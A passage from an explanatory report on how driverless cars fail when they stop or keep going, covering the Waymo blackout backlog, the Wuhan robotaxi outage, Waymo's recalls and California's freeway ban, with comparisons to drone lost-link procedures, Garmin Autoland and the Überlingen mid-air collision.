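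$$Q(t) = (\lambda - \mu)\,t, \qquad W(t) = \frac{Q(t)}{\mu}$$

The queue grows by 20 requests a minute. After only 4 minutes, a new request has to wait 2 minutes. After half an hour, 600 requests are waiting and the newest will take 15 minutes to reach the front. Small changes in the numbers make a large difference:

| Staff | Time per answer | Requests per minute | Waiting after 30 minutes | Wait for the newest request |
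|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30 s | 60 | 600 | 15 min |
| 25 | 30 s | 60 | 300 | 6 min |
| 20 | 45 s | 60 | 1,000 | 37.5 min |
| 20 | 30 s | 40 | 0 | None |

The backlog also outlasts the surge. If requests fall to 30 per minute after half an hour, the 20 staff reduce the queue by only 10 per minute and need another hour to clear it.

Real queues can be shorter or longer than in this model. A waiting car presumably doesn't send a new request every minute, so the queue can't grow much beyond the number of cars. But stationary cars get in the way of others, and staff may take longer to judge a crowded junction than an empty one. Waymo has about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, according to The Voice of San Francisco's report on a March 2026 city hearing about the blackout. At the hearing, the company declined to say how many remote operators it has per car.

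The order in which staff answer the cars' requests matters too. Bryant Walker Smith noticed that some of the robotaxis were blocking each other. If five are in line and staff answer the last one first, none of them can move. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he suggests that a system that treats each car as independent may have trouble clearing such a jam. He also suspects that the industry's methods for sorting and assigning requests are inadequate, which could make delays much longer than the staff shortage alone would.

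He wrote most of this before Waymo had explained the backlog, and he suggested that the cars might instead have lost their wireless connection or rejected whatever the staff recommended. A lost connection was plausible because the outage also knocked out cellular networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). But in its filing, Waymo attributes the slow answers to the number of requests.

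Walker Smith mainly criticises what a car does while it waits. He would class it as Level 4 if it keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition, but he thinks Level 3 is arguably the better description if it pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not. By that test, the cars that waited at San Francisco's junctions fell short of Level 4, because the dark signals did not physically prevent them from crossing or pulling over.

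### Blocked ambulances and fire crews

People had to retrieve at least 63 of the cars, and emergency workers moved at least two of these. SFCTA reports that at least three Waymo cars directly hindered the emergency services. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

The city also struggled to reach Waymo. City dispatchers called the company's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one spent 53 minutes on hold. Bilal Mahmood, a city supervisor, contrasted this with the 30 seconds he said the law requires. The surge in requests therefore delayed people trying to report blocked roads as well as the cars blocking them. At one fire, a robotaxi entered an area it was supposed to avoid, and a firefighter had to leave his work to deal with it, as Wang (2026) reports in *San Francisco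 leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*.

Waymo was slow to release its figures. At a regulator's conference on 9 January, a company representative acknowledged a "small number of instances" in which its cars had obstructed emergency vehicles, but would not give the number of stoppages, which he called a trade secret (Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026)). Waymo published that number three weeks later. It has still not told the city how long the cars blocked traffic, so the count does not distinguish a two-minute stop from an hour-long one.

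Waymo's main fix reduces the number of requests. Staff can now mark a region as blacked out, and cars there do not have to request confirmation at dark signals. An internal alert also warns the company when such requests suddenly increase. In the invented example, removing a third of the requests prevented any queue, so the main fix should help more than hiring a few extra people.

The fix has some risk. In a blackout, a signal that looks dark probably is dark, so human confirmation is less useful than usual, but some signals in the marked area may still have power. If a car fails to detect a red light at one of them, no person will check its decision to cross.

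### A hundred cars in Wuhan

Police in Wuhan began receiving reports at 8:57 pm on 31 March 2026 that robotaxis were blocking the roads, according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). The cars belonged to Apollo Go, a service run by the Chinese internet company Baidu. A traffic officer said at least 100 had stopped, in a video cited in The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. Some stood in fast lanes or in the middle of elevated roads with their hazard lights flashing (TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026)).

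The doors opened, but some passengers were afraid to get out because their cars had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China’s Wuhan*. Local media reported that some people stayed inside for nearly two hours. In another car, a screen showed a message that staff would arrive in about five minutes. When nobody came, the passenger pressed the emergency button, heard that help was on its way, and got out anyway.

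The police reported no injuries. Later articles mention several rear-end collisions, which is unsurprising when cars are stopped in fast traffic after dark.

The published explanations of the cause don't agree:

- **A lost connection.** 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), an article published a hundred days after the outage, reports that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered their minimal-risk strategy and made them stop where they were. It names no source for this. A passenger did say that customer service had blamed a network fault, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).
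- **A command from Baidu.** NOWnews' *中國百輛「蘿蔔快跑」癱瘓釀事故初步原因曝！傳北京停發牌照* cites reports by Nikkei Asia and Reuters about a preliminary finding. It blames Baidu engineers, who allegedly ordered moving cars to stop on the spot so that they could collect data, without authorisation.
- **A safety check.** An industry insider quoted by FintecDaily thought that something unexpected had probably triggered the cars' self-checks. This could fit a lost connection, but it does not identify the original problem.

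The second account is the most specific and refers to an investigation, but it is second-hand. Investigators planned to finish their report by the end of May. By late July, neither Baidu nor the government had disclosed the details of the cause, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026), and FintecDaily wrote in September that Baidu still had not.

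The difference matters for the remedy. If the connection failed, the fault was outside the cars, but their fallback was poor. A car that can steer, brake and detect traffic should be able to leave a ring road without a cloud connection, so stopping in its lane would fall short of the minimal risk condition (MRC) that Walker Smith expects. A proposed national standard, ready for approval in June, would require a car's own system to keep control in a reasonable way when communications are unstable or remote assistance fails.

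If engineers sent a stop command, better driving software might not have helped, because the cars would have been following their operator's command. Baidu would instead need limits on who can stop a moving car remotely, where it may stop, and how many cars one command can reach.

Baidu suspended the service in Wuhan the next day. The authorities froze new robotaxi permits in April, as The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026) reported. They gradually resumed issuing them after an industry-wide safety review ended in late June. In August, people could call the cars again in some outlying districts of Wuhan, but not in the busy centre.

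### When moving again did the harm

An accident in San Francisco in October 2023 makes it harder to say that a stopped driverless car should always clear the lane. A human driver hit a pedestrian, and a car from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company at the time, then struck her as well. The Cruise car stopped, then pulled over with the woman underneath. It dragged her 20 feet (about 6 m), according to Gioino (2026) in *萝卜快跑”大规模故障后,自动驾驶牌照被曝暂停发放*.

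Pulling over is normally the better fallback, but here the software had misread the situation after the impact and carried out a manoeuvre suited to a different kind of collision. The controller would not have registered this error as uncertainty, so nothing would have prompted it to wait or call for help. There was no rule conflict either. Staying in the lane would have been right even though it blocked the road.

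The accident suggests another condition for the hierarchies of stopping places described earlier. After a collision, a car should make sure that nobody is under it or against it before it moves to a better place. If it can't, a person should look first. The car may then stay in the lane for several minutes, which is also dangerous on a motorway, but if it has just hit someone, that is strong evidence that a person may be close by.

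### What the known incidents have in common

In *When Stopping Fails*, Tandon and colleagues list more cases in a table with 11 entries from between 2022 and 2026. In one, about ten robotaxis stopped at the same time in the narrow streets of San Francisco's North Beach and could not clear the road. In another, several cars in Austin pulled over because of severe weather but partly blocked traffic where they stopped, including on a ramp. San Francisco's transport agency also reported that cars repeatedly stopped in the way of buses and streetcars. The table includes the Austin ambulance case mentioned earlier, in which emergency workers had to steer the car away by hand.

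Only six of the table's eleven entries are about cars or robotaxis that stopped in a bad place or too suddenly. Another is about a food-delivery robot that got in the way of a fire engine. In the other four, the complaint is mainly about something else: a car that drove at night without headlights, one that drove away from police officers, cars that entered emergency scenes and ran into fallen wires, and the Cruise dragging.

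Tandon and colleagues drew on news reports, public hearings and city documents, but don't explain how they searched for cases or why they chose these. Five of the 11 entries come from a single hearing of a California Assembly committee. They acknowledge that the list is not comprehensive, but want it to be representative of the problems that driverless cars have with people. Nobody can check that without knowing how they selected the cases. The cases do establish that such obstructions happen in more than one city, but not how often they happen per mile or per stop.

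The table also sorts the incidents into failures of perception, planning and control. These labels are partly guesses, because the cause of a stop is rarely visible from outside. Some of these incidents may have involved rule conflicts, but the public descriptions do not contain enough information to tell. For example, a rule-following car could have no permitted action if the only way to clear a path for an ambulance is to mount the kerb or cross a solid line.

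The paper's table describes a pedestrian whom a robotaxi dragged after a human driver had hit her. The text describes a pedestrian pinned under a tyre, and attributes the worsening of the harm to the car's sudden stop. If these are the same accident, the table's description is more useful, because the car did the avoidable damage when it started moving again.

### Why a whole fleet can stop at once

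Robotaxis in a fleet share their software, maps, data connections and remote staff, so a problem with any of these can affect all of them. Human drivers also get into trouble together, for example on sudden ice, but each decides separately, so one driver who hesitates at a dark traffic signal does not make drivers across the city hesitate.

When driverless cars depend on shared systems, such as a server, the consequences of stopping can be worse even if the average number of stops stays the same. In a hypothetical fleet of 100 cars, each car has a one-in-1,000 chance per day of stopping in a lane. If the causes are unrelated, one car stops about every ten days. If the only cause is a shared server that fails one day in 1,000, the average is the same, but all 100 cars stop within minutes of each other about once every 2.7 years.

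When many cars stop at once, the company has too few people to recover them. With ten recovery crews that need 20 minutes per car, a car that stops alone stands in the road for 20 minutes. If 100 cars stop together, the average is 110 minutes and the last car stands there for 200. That is five and a half times as much standing time as 100 separate stops would produce and, if the risk per second is the same, five and a half times as many expected crashes. Cars that stop together also block more of the roads that the crews need to use.

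Driverless cars can also get stuck repeatedly at one place. In March 2026, people in Culver City, California, reported that Waymo cars had kept getting stuck on the same right turn over several days, according to FOX 11's *Rogue Waymo causing traffic jams in Culver City*. The cause was unknown, but if something about a junction causes one car to get stuck, it is likely to affect others running the same software.

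A disaster can knock out traffic signals, cut connections and multiply requests for assistance all at once, so a fleet is likely to fail in an emergency, when failure does the most harm. Koopman asked what would have happened if the San Francisco blackout had been an earthquake, with thousands of robotaxis in the road. Walker Smith and his colleague Matt Wansley had already called for emergency planning that covers lost communications, overwhelmed assistants and too few recovery crews. Such plans could specify when a company must start taking cars off the road. In San Francisco, service was suspended almost an hour after requests surged, and in the invented example the two-minute waits began after four minutes.

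A shared system also has an advantage over human drivers because engineers can correct every car at once. Waymo's new blackout message depends on this. But such a message can spread a mistake to the whole fleet, so it would be safer to try it on a few cars first when there is time.

### The stops that prevented crashes

The known incidents make stopping look worse than it is, because a car that blocks an ambulance gets into the news, but there is usually no public record when a car avoids a collision by stopping for half a minute. Some stops at San Francisco's dark traffic signals probably prevented crashes, but nobody has counted them.

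Waymo offered the closest thing to counterevidence at the March hearing, where a representative said its cars in San Francisco have 88% fewer crashes involving serious injury or worse than human drivers do. This is Waymo's own figure, and it covers everything about how the cars drive, including their speed and attention, so no one can tell from it how much of the difference comes from stopping when the software is unsure.

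Waymo could better judge whether the checks were worth the delays by counting how often its staff told a car not to cross. If they refused one request in 100, the checks may have stopped many bad decisions, but at one in 100,000, the cars held up traffic for very little benefit. The company's filing does not include this figure. Engineers could also use recordings of real stops to simulate what would have happened if the car had driven on, although the result would depend on how the simulated drivers reacted.

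Such a count would have to separate the stop from the wait that follows it. If a car stops for a cyclist it nearly failed to detect, the benefit comes in the first few seconds. Once the cyclist has gone, waiting another 15 minutes prevents no harm unless another danger remains, and the car may be blocking an ambulance.

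## What has happened when driverless cars kept going?

Since September 2025, Waymo's robotaxis have driven past stopped school buses, into flood water and through freeway lanes that road crews had closed. In the school-bus cases, two rules conflicted and the software gave priority to the wrong one. The other cases are harder to classify, because a car that fails to recognise a hazard can behave just like one that recognises it but gives it too little weight.

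Most of the evidence comes from Waymo itself. When a company recalls vehicles in the United States, it has to report the defect to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, which publishes the report. Waymo owns all its cars and updates their software remotely, so a recall doesn't bring them into a workshop. Five of its recalls concern cars that moved when they should have stopped, waited or stayed out:

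| Recall | Filed | Vehicles | What happened | First remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25E084 | 10 December 2025 | 3,067 | Cars moved off while a school bus was still signalling them to stop | New software |
| 26E026 | 6 May 2026 | 3,791 | On faster roads, cars might slow but not stop for flood water | Limits on where and when cars drive |
| 26E035 | 17 June 2026 | 3,871 | Cars drove at speed through freeway work zones | Freeway restrictions, then new software |
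| 26E086 | 19 November 2026 | 4,488 | Cars entered closed freeway lanes | No driverless freeway trips |
| 26E087 | 19 November 2026 | 4,488 | A car moved off after losing sight of the officer who had stopped it | New software |

The two November recalls each appear to cover the whole fleet, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

### Moving off from a school bus

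Waymo's cars had one rule to stay stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, and a conflicting rule to avoid impeding priority vehicles, which include public buses and school buses. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explains that a car waiting for a school bus could calculate that it was in the way of that bus or another priority vehicle. The car then moved off to clear the way while the bus was still signalling it to stop.

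The second rule had been in the software for some time without causing this. An update released on 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do, and it reached most of the fleet in mid-September. After that, cars began to classify themselves as obstructions while they waited for school buses.

A new forecasting method can expose a problem in penalties that were set earlier. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the controller assigns a penalty of 50 to moving off too early and 100 to impeding a bus. If it estimates a 30% chance that the car is impeding the bus, waiting has an expected penalty of 30, which is less than 50, so the car stays. If a new prediction method raises the estimate to 60%, the expected penalty of waiting rises to 60 and the car goes, even though the penalties themselves haven't changed. Tests with the old forecasts would not have revealed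 the problem.

In many of these encounters, the rules may not have really conflicted. A bus that has stopped for children is staying where it is, so a car that waits for it normally follows both rules. Waymo changed the priority so that the car no longer puts moving out of the way above staying stopped for the bus. This is more robust than correcting the forecast alone, because forecasts will sometimes be wrong again.

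The first known case was on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on. Engineers found the cause in October, and Waymo updated the fleet between 5 and 17 November. Waymo knew of 12 police citations and no collisions. It points out that the cars could still detect and avoid people while passing a bus, but this gives less protection at higher speeds. A car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 1.5 m to stop from 5 mph but 11 m from 20 mph, and a child may step out from behind the bus closer than that.

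The violations continued after the update. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* mentions at least five later ones. A letter listing 19 incidents in Austin, Texas, had asked Waymo to stop driving at the times in question, and Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, wrote to the company to ask whether it had done so. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the 2025 update had failed. Most of the violations under review happened after Waymo said it had installed the fix, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

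The recall may have been too narrow, because it covered only cars that had stopped, or were stopping, and then moved off. NHTSA had opened its original investigation after a Waymo car came out of a side street and passed in front of a stopped bus. If a car doesn't recognise from that angle that it has to stop, changing the order of two rules will not help.

### Slowing down for flood water

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) speed limit. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo writes that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross and "proceeded at reduced speed". Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026) reports that this happened in San Antonio, Texas, during extreme weather, and that nobody was hurt. According to Traffic Technology Today, another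 empty Waymo car had to be rescued from high water on 4 April.

Detection had worked, at least in part, so the fault lay in what the car did next. Waymo does not name a competing rule, but it limits the defect to "higher speed roadways", where stopping in the lane is more dangerous. A controller that weighs the risk of stopping against the risk of entering deep water could behave this way. Suppose that entering deep water has a penalty of 100, and that stopping in the lane has a penalty of 1 on a quiet street and 10 on a fast road. The controller would stop on the quiet street if the chance of deep water is above 1%, but on the fast road only if it is above 10%. At a 5% chance, it would stop on the quiet street but keep driving on the fast road.

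Another possible explanation is that designers made the car less ready to stop at speed because wet tarmac was causing false alarms. Whatever the reason, slowing down was a poor compromise. It helps in a shallow puddle and gives the sensors more time, but a car that enters deep water slowly can still lose control or get stuck.

On the day of the incident, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to stop its cars from driving when and where flooding was more likely on faster roads. This interim remedy did not change how the cars decide whether to stop or keep going. NHTSA told Waymo to file an amended report describing the final remedy, which was still in development. The first restrictions may not have been enough. In May, the company paused service in Georgia and Texas over cars entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after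 construction zone incidents*.

### Through the cones

Waymo lists 13 work-zone events in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Six were in Phoenix, one on 11 April and five on 19 April, when cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned roadworks. The other seven were on 18 May in the San Francisco Bay Area, where cars drove between cones into lanes with active construction.

According to the filing, the cars were "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", failing to recognise the work zone, or both. Waymo states that the cars in the Phoenix events did not recognise the closure signs, so at most seven of the 13 events could be cases of wrong priority. The company does not say how many of those seven had each cause or what the other hazards were.

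A passenger's account in CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* suggests what such a hazard might look like. Elliot Slade said he was riding towards San Francisco in May when the lanes began to merge and cars were moving over on all sides. His Waymo sped up through the work zone, and police chased it until it left the freeway. A coned-off lane can be the emptiest part of the road at a merge. A planner that strongly avoids other vehicles but only weakly avoids cones will tend to steer towards that lane, even though workers may be standing further along.

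Waymo addressed both causes with new software that was better at recognizing work zones and gave them more priority over other freeway hazards. The software also made a car slow down when it detected that it might be in a work zone, which gives the car and the workers more time if the first two changes fail. Waymo also added better advance information about planned roadworks and more ways for remote staff to help a car that had entered a closure. It had restricted freeway driving in April and again in May, and began to resume service on 25 June.

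The cars entered closed lanes again in the autumn. Rivers reports eight events between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November, Waymo changed its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the recall notice for 26E086, quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Rivers reports three more events on 9 November, when three cars drove into lanes that crews had marked off with cones.

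The 11 autumn events show that the June remedy had not solved the problem. Comparing them with the 13 in spring doesn't show whether it helped much, because the filings don't include the number of freeway miles driven or closures met, and Waymo had added Austin to its freeway service in September. The events also came in clusters, and the seven cars that entered work zones in one area on one day may have shared a single weakness.

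### Passing a police traffic break

On 6 November, a Waymo tried to pass California Highway Patrol officers who were carrying out a traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. In a traffic break, as Hogan explains, one or more patrol cars zigzag slowly across all the lanes with their lights on so that nobody can pass. This opens a gap in the traffic ahead of them, where crews can remove debris or clear an accident. The Waymo drove briefly onto the shoulder before police blocked that too, according to Rivers.

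The gap in traffic protects people only if no car gets through. Suppose officers slow the traffic from 100 to 50 km/h over the 6 km before a crew's position. The slowed traffic takes 7.2 minutes to arrive instead of 3.6, so the crew gets 3.6 minutes of empty road. A car that passes the officers at the start and drives at 100 km/h arrives just as the crew steps out.

Nobody has published how Waymo's software classified the patrol cars. It may have classed them as slow vehicles to overtake, or recognised them as police but still given too much weight to making progress. The June remedy had improved the response to emergency vehicles, but Waymo describes that improvement as applying when a car detects that it may be in a work zone. A traffic break has no cones or closure signs, so the improvement may not have applied.

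### California closes its freeways to Waymo

On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from operating driverless cars on any of the state's freeways. The order restricts the company's deployment and driverless testing permits, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). The DMV announced the order on 17 November and called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered active work zones. It cited the traffic break and an incident in which three Waymos entered a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame.

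The date of the Burlingame incident is uncertain. SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up* and Rzeczpospolita's *Policja spowalniała ruch. Robotaksówka Waymo próbowała ominąć radiowozy* date the work-zone entry to 5 November, but the recall notice describes three cars entering closed lanes on 9 November. There may have been two incidents, or the press may have the date wrong. If the Burlingame incident happened on the 9th, it came after the latest software change and only two days before the order, which would help explain why the DMV chose a complete ban.

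Waymo then suspended driverless freeway trips everywhere. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). This was the second halt to its freeway rides in California that year, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter). The company still tests on freeways with trained staff behind the wheel.

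The DMV will review the restriction once Waymo provides evidence that its cars can handle work zones, emergency vehicles and similar situations. At the end of November, Waymo was still working on a remedy for 26E086, and its cars remained off the freeways.

### An officer out of sight

A crash on 8 May 2026, at an intersection where police were directing traffic by hand, led to recall 26E087. TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi* reports that an officer signalled a Waymo to stop and it stopped at the line. Crossing traffic then briefly hid the officer. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*.

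The car could have obeyed the officer by staying where it was, so this was not a rule conflict. The software apparently treated the signal as lasting only while the officer was in view, whereas a human driver assumes that an order to stop holds until someone lifts it.

Storing the order solves this, but if the officer leaves while a lorry blocks the view, a car waiting for that officer's permission will never move. The stored order therefore needs a way to end, such as a working signal visibly taking over or a call to remote assistance after a set time. Waymo rolled out its update between mid-September and 6 November, but the published accounts don't describe how the new software determines that an order has lapsed.

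### Failed recognition or wrong priority?

A controller that weighs expected costs can make recognition and priority hard to separate. Let $P$ be its estimate of the probability that a lane is closed, $b$ the penalty for driving in a closed lane, and $h$ the expected cost of the hazard that it would avoid by moving over. It enters the lane when

$$P\,b < h$$

Suppose $b$ is 100 and $h$ is 50. A car that puts the probability of a closure at 100% stays out, but one that puts it at 40% calculates an expected cost of 40 for entering, which is less than $h$, and goes in. Better recognition would keep it out, and so would doubling $b$, which raises the expected cost to 80. Engineers can classify the same event as a failure of recognition or of priority, depending on whether they think the probability or $b$ was wrong.

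It is easier to tell why a car crossed the cones if its rules are ranked and the closure rule switches on at a definite level of confidence. A log would show whether that rule was active at the time. If it was inactive, the car failed to recognize the closure. If it was active and a higher rule overrode it, the rules were ranked in the wrong order.

Waymo does not disclose whether its controller ranks rules or weights them. The word "prioritizing" in two of the filings suggests a ranking, but an engineer who had raised a weight might use the same word. Outsiders can't tell from the incidents either, because both designs can produce the same movement. A simulation could help distinguish them if testers kept the closure certain and gradually increased the hazard in the open lane. A car that uses weights will eventually cross the cones, while a car that ranks the closure higher never will.

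Waymo may also have changed how its cars drive for reasons outside the recalls. SlashGear mentions reports that the company had made them more aggressive so that they would seem confident. That could lead the cars to move rather than stop in many close decisions, but none of the filings connects the change with these events.

Regulators could ask companies for more detail about each event without requiring the source code. A company could report when the car first detected the bus, water or cones, how certain the detection was, which other actions the software evaluated and why it ruled them out. Those facts would show whether a remedy addressed the cause.

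### Keeping the cars away from the problem

Waymo first responded to flood water and closed lanes by restricting where its cars could go. Such restrictions narrow the operational design domain (ODD) and can take effect before engineers find and test a better decision rule. The flood restrictions, for example, took effect on the day of the incident.

Narrowing the ODD works best for dangers that someone can predict. Road agencies plan most construction, so a company can often keep its cars off a closed ramp in advance. But nobody can map a traffic break beforehand, and a storm may flood a road that the company considered safe. Taking the cars off freeways altogether covers these cases too, but it makes trips across a city much longer.

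The restriction also does not change how the planner makes decisions. A car that gives too little weight to cones on a freeway may do the same near roadworks on a city street, although at lower speeds. Lifting the restriction safely therefore requires evidence about the car's decisions, which an incident-free period without freeway driving does not provide.

### No collisions, and what that shows

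In response to the California order, Waymo said that the recent work-zone encounters on Route 101 involved no injuries or collisions. It also reported none in the 11 autumn events. A car that enters a closed lane may still brake for anyone in it, and Hogan doubts that the traffic-break incident would have ended very badly.

Eleven events are too few to show that such entries are safe. Even if one in five led to a collision, there would be about a 9% chance of 11 entries without a collision. The events in each cluster were probably similar, so they provide less evidence than 11 independent trials would.

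Waymo also claims that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, as Rivers notes. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* comes closest to an independent check. Its analysis of federal data found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling. Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles had tripled in the previous year, but it had also put more cars on the road. The analysis supports the claim that the cars are improving, but it neither confirms nor refutes the 95% figure because a falling rate doesn't show how the cars compare with human drivers.

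Even if that figure is right, it is weak evidence about safety in work zones. Suppose human drivers would have had 100 serious crashes over the same distance and Waymo's cars had 5. If a Waymo then drove into a road crew, the total would rise to 6 and the advantage would fall from 95% to 94%. A rare danger barely changes an average over all driving, and the people exposed to this one are workers who rely on the cones.

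The average does matter for judging the ban's overall effect on safety. If passengers switch to human drivers for freeway trips, and Waymo's cars are much safer on freeways overall, the ban could cause more crashes than it prevents. Checking this would require separate crash rates for freeways, where Waymo had carried passengers for only about a year.

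## What do aircraft, ships and trains do instead of stopping?

An aeroplane cannot stop in flight, and a ship that stops its engine drifts. A train can usually stop safely because signals keep other trains away. A train normally has a state it can hold safely without further decisions, and a ship may have one for a few hours. An aeroplane has none until it lands, so its operators plan the fallback before take-off, and aviation authorities have had to settle which instruction a crew should follow when two conflict.

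### When an uncrewed aircraft loses its link

Many uncrewed aircraft have a pilot on the ground who controls them by radio or satellite. If that connection fails, the aircraft follows a lost-link procedure that the operator loaded before the flight. Typically, it continues on its route for a set time in case the link returns, and its transponder sends a code that alerts air traffic controllers. It then flies to an agreed point and circles there. If the link is still down after a time limit, it flies to a landing site or, as a last resort, to an empty area where it can crash without hurting anyone. Controllers who have the plan beforehand know where the aircraft will go and can keep other aircraft out of its way.

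Circling resembles a car's wait at the roadside, but it uses up energy. Suppose a small drone loses its link 6 km from home with 15 minutes of battery left. At 12 m/s it needs 500 seconds to get back, so in calm air it can circle for at most 400 seconds before it has to leave. Against a headwind of 6 m/s, the return takes 1,000 seconds, and the drone cannot reach home even if it leaves at once. The plan therefore needs a nearer landing site and a latest departure time for each site. A car's hierarchy of stopping places is similar, but a car on the shoulder can reconsider later, while a circling drone can reach fewer sites as its battery drains.

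A plan made in advance can also be wrong by the time the aircraft needs it. A drone that flies straight home at a preset height may encounter a crane that nobody knew about. With a lost-link procedure, the aircraft doesn't need to ask anyone for instructions, but it still has to avoid obstacles.

### Landing without a pilot

In a crewed aeroplane, the pilot is normally the fallback. Garmin's Autoland is for emergencies in which the pilot cannot fly. A passenger can start it with a button, or it can start automatically. Before the aeroplane stops, Autoland has to choose an airport based on factors such as distance, weather, fuel and runway length, announce its intentions by radio, and land. It then brakes to a halt and shuts down the engines.

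Autoland's first confirmed use in a real emergency was on 20 December 2025, according to King Air Magazine. A Beechcraft King Air B200 lost cabin pressure at 23,000 ft, and FLYING's *Garmin Autoland Passes First Real World Test* reports that the system activated automatically. The two pilots were conscious but chose to monitor it rather than switch it off, because the flying conditions were complex. It landed them unhurt at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver. According to the Federal Aviation Administration's statement in ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025), the pilot had lost communication with air traffic control.

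*King Air B200 Lands After Garmin Autoland Activation* (Thurber, 2025) reports that the aeroplane flew to Oklahoma City the next day at 11,000 ft. People can breathe at that height without a pressurised cabin, so the flight suggests that the aeroplane was fit to fly apart from its pressurisation.

The landing shows that Autoland can work outside tests, but one success is compatible with almost any failure rate. It also didn't fully test the case Garmin designed the system for, because the pilots could have taken over. But they chose to leave the system alone, unlike the drivers in Karakaya's simulator, who often interrupted a fallback that was working.

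### Opposite orders over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, two aircraft collided near the German town of Überlingen, killing all 71 people on board. One was a Russian Tupolev carrying 69 people from Moscow to Barcelona, and the other was a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots. Zurich air traffic control was handling both, and they were flying at about 36,000 ft. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency, reconstructs the last minute before the collision.

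Both aircraft had the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which detects other aircraft by their transponders. TCAS first alerts the crew to nearby traffic. If the danger grows, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb or descend. The units in the two aircraft coordinate so that one crew receives "climb" and the other "descend". The air traffic controller learns of an advisory only if a crew reports it by radio.

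| Seconds before the collision | Boeing | Tupolev |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 43 | Flies level | Air traffic controller orders a descent |
| 36 | TCAS: "descend"; the pilot complies | TCAS: "climb"; the crew is starting to descend |
| 29 | Descends | Air traffic controller repeats the order |
| 22 | TCAS: "increase descent" | Descends |
| 13 | Crew reports its TCAS descent; the air traffic controller misses it | Descends |
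| 8 | Descends | TCAS: "increase climb" |
| 0 | Collides at 34,890 ft | Collides at 34,890 ft |

In the Tupolev, the copilot pointed out the TCAS instruction to climb. The captain answered that the air traffic controller was guiding them down. The pilot at the controls briefly pulled back, and the descent stopped steepening. Then the controller repeated his order to descend, and the pilot pushed the nose down again. The controller also told the crew that the other aircraft was to their right, when it was coming from the left.

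Either instruction could have prevented the collision if both crews had acted on it. Instead, each crew obeyed a different source, and their manoeuvres cancelled out because both aircraft descended about 1,100 ft in the last 36 seconds. The Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 ft below the Boeing if the Boeing had stayed level, and the Boeing would have passed well below the Tupolev if the Tupolev had climbed.

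The Tupolev crew had no clear rule about whether to obey TCAS or air traffic control. Their operating manual prohibited any manoeuvre against a TCAS advisory, yet BFU found that the manual's description of TCAS gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions. The manual did rank ground proximity warnings above TCAS advisories, so its writers had seen the need for an order of priority.

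The right-of-way rules did not help either. Under the international rule, the Boeing had to give way because the Tupolev was on its right, and the Tupolev had to hold its heading and speed. Russia had published a different rule, under which a pilot who sees another aircraft at the same height descends if it is on the left and climbs if it is on the right. Under that rule, the Tupolev would have descended and the Boeing would have climbed, the reverse of what TCAS advised. The Russian rule did not apply over Germany, where the aircraft collided, and BFU does not list it among the causes.

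The BFU also lists failures in the control room. The air traffic controller was working alone at two workstations while his colleague rested. Maintenance had disabled the visual alert that would have shown him the conflict, and the main telephone lines were down. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger two minutes before the collision but could not reach him by phone. A rule of precedence would have dealt only with the last 36 seconds, though in this case that would have been enough to prevent the collision.

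### Making the order explicit

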